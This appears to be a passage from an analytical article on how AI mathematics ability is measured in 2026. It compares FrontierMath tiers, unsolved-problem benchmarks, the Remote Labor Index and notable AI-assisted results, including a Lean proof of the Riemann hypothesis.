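| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% |

Astra's score of 97.6% means it missed one of the 41 private problems. It solved four more than Claude Fable 5, a lead that could be partly luck. OpenAI published these figures itself, but they are consistent with Epoch AI's ranking. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* ranked Astra first, with a record score, on an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks.

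OpenAI calls Tier 4 saturated, and that seems right for its own model, since a better one could solve only one more problem. But Tier 4 doesn't support Yang-Hui He's broader conclusion that AI can solve a typical well-defined research problem 90% of the time. The problem writers already knew the answers, and they chose problems that end in a single checkable result, whereas much of mathematical research consists of finding proofs. A model can also reach the right result by an easier route than the writer intended. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently after finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

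## Tests that use unsolved problems or paid work

In 2026 Epoch AI released two benchmarks of unsolved mathematics problems. The problems have no answer key, so models can't memorise the answers and errors in a key can't lower their scores. They can also be as hard as research problems, because nobody has to solve them before the test begins.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, give another reason for such tests. AI had already solved several open problems, but it was often unclear how many others it had failed to solve or how much mathematicians had helped. A benchmark fixes the problems and budget in advance and counts the failures too.

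Marking is the main difficulty with these tests. First Proof, a project that keeps the solutions to its problems unpublished, relies on people to read the proofs. In its second round, thirty experts reviewed 39 proofs for only ten problems. Epoch AI checks answers by computer, which is cheaper but rules out the many problems whose solutions a computer can't check. Its two benchmarks have about 50 and 68 problems, compared with HLE's 2,500. Nobody can be sure that every open problem has a solution the test would accept, so a perfect score may be impossible.

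### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Working mathematicians propose the problems for this benchmark, and an editorial board reviews their importance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four grades of importance. "Moderately interesting" problems are at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on them. A strong researcher would be satisfied with a "solid result" as a typical piece of their work, and a "major advance" would interest people across a broad area such as number theory. A "breakthrough" could be one of the year's best results in mathematics.

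Each problem has its own checking program, called a verifier. Verifiers work best when a solution is hard to find but easy to check. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, where any two rows agree in exactly half of the columns. A computer can quickly check a grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, but the number of possible grids has more than 134,000 digits. In August 2026 an Anthropic researcher reported a solution and credited three people and Claude. Epoch AI (2026) provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI.

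Another problem was to find a polynomial whose roots have a particular set of symmetries, the Mathieu group M23. M23 was the last of the sporadic groups, a small family of exceptional groups, without a known polynomial of this kind. A team working with AI found one, but one member said that separating the human reasoning from the AI's would be practically impossible. Epoch AI at first counted the solution as human. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for problems in which AI was essential but did not work alone.

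In a September lecture, Yang-Hui He counted ten solved problems out of 49, five by AI alone and five by people with AI:

| Grade | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 22 | 6 |
| Solid result | 18 | 2 |
| Major advance | 6 | 1 |
| Breakthrough | 3 | 1 |

Models solved almost the same share of problems in the two lower grades (8 of 40) as in the two higher ones (2 of 9). The numbers are small, but the similarity is plausible because the grades measure importance, and more important problems aren't always harder.

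The ten problems solved out of 49 are the combined total for everyone who has tried, not a score for any one model. Epoch AI retires each problem once someone solves it and doesn't publish percentage scores for individual models. It also estimates, very roughly, that 10 to 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could confirm. If so, the ten solved problems are 23 to 34% of those that do.

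Epoch AI's changelog is consistent with the total of 49. The set had 50 problems at the end of July, and by mid-September Epoch AI had removed one because solving it required a counterexample that might be too large to check. Yang-Hui He's count predates OpenAI's large release of AI results in October, so the number solved may be higher by now.

A test without an answer key can still have faults. In July Epoch AI dropped two problems because their verifiers might not have recognised correct solutions. It also dropped the first problem AI had solved, a 2019 conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson, after deciding it was not important enough. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* had earlier reported Brian's view that a solution would be publishable in a standard specialist journal.

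### FrontierMath Erdős

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems that vary enormously in difficulty. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose the 68 conjectures that seemed hardest and most interesting from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. Anyone who solved one of the 68 could expect to publish the result in a high-level journal.

Models must write their solutions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A program called Comparator accepts a solution only if it proves exactly the right statement and makes no extra assumptions. Because Lean can express general proofs, this benchmark can include many problems that the verifiers in Open Problems could not check. Models can also disprove a conjecture, so false conjectures are still valid problems.

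Each model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It has mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers, but no internet access. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. Two earlier OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none.

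Astra's lead of two problems probably wasn't luck, although a lead that small easily could be. Counting additional attempts with other budgets and settings, Astra solved one of the two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. It also solved three more problems at least once. All these attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems, whereas the standard run cost roughly $10,000 per solution.

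Erdős posed one of the three extra problems in 1931. It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two groups of numbers have the same total. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) form such a set, and the largest of them is half of 2^n. Erdős asked whether the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Mathematicians had found sets in which it is about 22% of 2^n. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as you like if n is large enough, so the answer is no. This solution cost $405 in the standard run, over the $300 limit, so it doesn't count towards the 3%.

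The scores probably understate how much mathematics the models can do, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. A model could find a correct argument but run out of money before finishing the Lean version. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the written proof could cite.

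Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people or AI had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. Future models may train on these solutions, so Epoch AI can leave out the solved problems and compare models on the other 51. But every model in the September run would score zero on those 51, so the test could no longer tell those models apart.

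### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index, from the two organisations that made HLE, tests whether AI can do paid work. It has 240 real projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's version is at least as good.

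Unlike an open problem, each project is known to be possible, because someone has already done it. But the projects have no single correct result that a program could check for, so evaluators have to assess each new model's work themselves, and their judgements are partly subjective.

When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent completed six projects, or 2.5% of the total. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* identifies that agent as Manus and gives 1.7% for GPT-5. At about that time, GPT-5 scored around 25% on both HLE and the original FrontierMath.

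Scores have since risen quickly. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% in mid-2026, although part of the gain may have come from better software around the model. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3%, or about 99 projects, for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The best system still falls short of the professional on more than half of the projects.

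### Do high scores carry over to research?

The table compares three models on the hardest FrontierMath problems that have known answers and on the two newer kinds of test. Astra's Erdős score is for its pre-release version.

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4, v2 | FrontierMath Erdős | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | about 75% | 0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 0% | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 3% | about 21% |

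The models that score higher on Tier 4 also do better on paid work, and the top scorer is the only one to solve any Erdős problems. Three models are too few to prove a connection, and newer models tend to be better at most things. But the table does show that a Tier 4 score is a very poor estimate of the share of research problems a model can solve.

OpenAI's October release gives a larger sample. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, or 9%. About 63% of the 372 are full solutions, which is 6% of the problems it was given. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so OpenAI's mathematicians were not steering each proof.

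Six percent is far below the 90% that Yang-Hui He inferred from Tier 4. The comparison is a little unfair to him, since much everyday research is easier than open problems, which people have already failed to solve. It is still remarkable that a model can solve more than 200 of these problems, at a typical cost of perhaps $100 to $1,000 each.

A model can also produce an important result while failing a fixed test. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said Claude Fable 5 had helped to find. The conjecture says that a polynomial map satisfying a simple condition always has a polynomial inverse. Two months later the same model scored zero on FrontierMath Erdős. Outside a benchmark, people can pick a promising problem and try as often as they like, so a famous success is weak evidence of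 how often a model succeeds.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) notes that he had worked with internal Claude models. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also reports that several independently written checkers had accepted it.

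Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The proof also depended on volunteers, who had built the Lean library Mathlib, and on experts, who had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Without that statement, a computer could have confirmed that the code proved some theorem, but not that the theorem was the Riemann hypothesis.

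People also played an important part in August, when Claude reached a partial result about the zeta function after someone at Anthropic asked it to work on the full hypothesis. Anthropic says Claude offered to write up the result and recommended that a number theorist check it. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then worked out what was new and how it related to earlier research.

The proof shows that AI can contribute to mathematics at the highest level. It is much less useful for judging benchmarks, because unreleased models produced it with an expert's guidance, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many attempts failed.

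#### Calculation and new ideas

Critics often say that tests that mark only the final answer reward calculation more than new ideas. A model can work out small cases on a computer, spot a pattern and give the right number without being able to prove it. On this view, FrontierMath scores rose because models became very good at calculating, and the models should do much worse when they have to write proofs.

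The scores of zero on FrontierMath Erdős fit this prediction, but the small budgets and the extra work of writing proofs in Lean could also explain them. The October results count against the prediction. If models were mainly good at calculation, most of their successes should be counterexamples, which a computer search can sometimes find, but only 78 of the 372 results (21%) were. Most of the others were general proofs. I think this rules out the strong form of the criticism, though a high score on an answer-only test is still poor evidence that a model can write proofs.

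It is harder to say whether the proofs contain new ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems, and called the solutions "deeply creative". Another October paper proved that the zeta function has no zeros in a large region where the Riemann hypothesis predicts none, and described its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Much good human mathematics also combines known methods in new ways. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to find many uses for the new ideas in the 372 papers once they understand them.

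All these tests give the model a problem to solve, but choosing the problem is a large part of research. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that finding the right statement of a key intermediate result is often much harder than proving it. Yang-Hui He and colleagues proposed the Birch Test, named after the number theorist Bryan Birch, to assess whether AI can find problems worth studying. To pass, an AI must produce, without human help, a clear conjecture that is hard and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on. Yang-Hui He wrote in autumn 2026 that no major conjecture from AI had yet passed.
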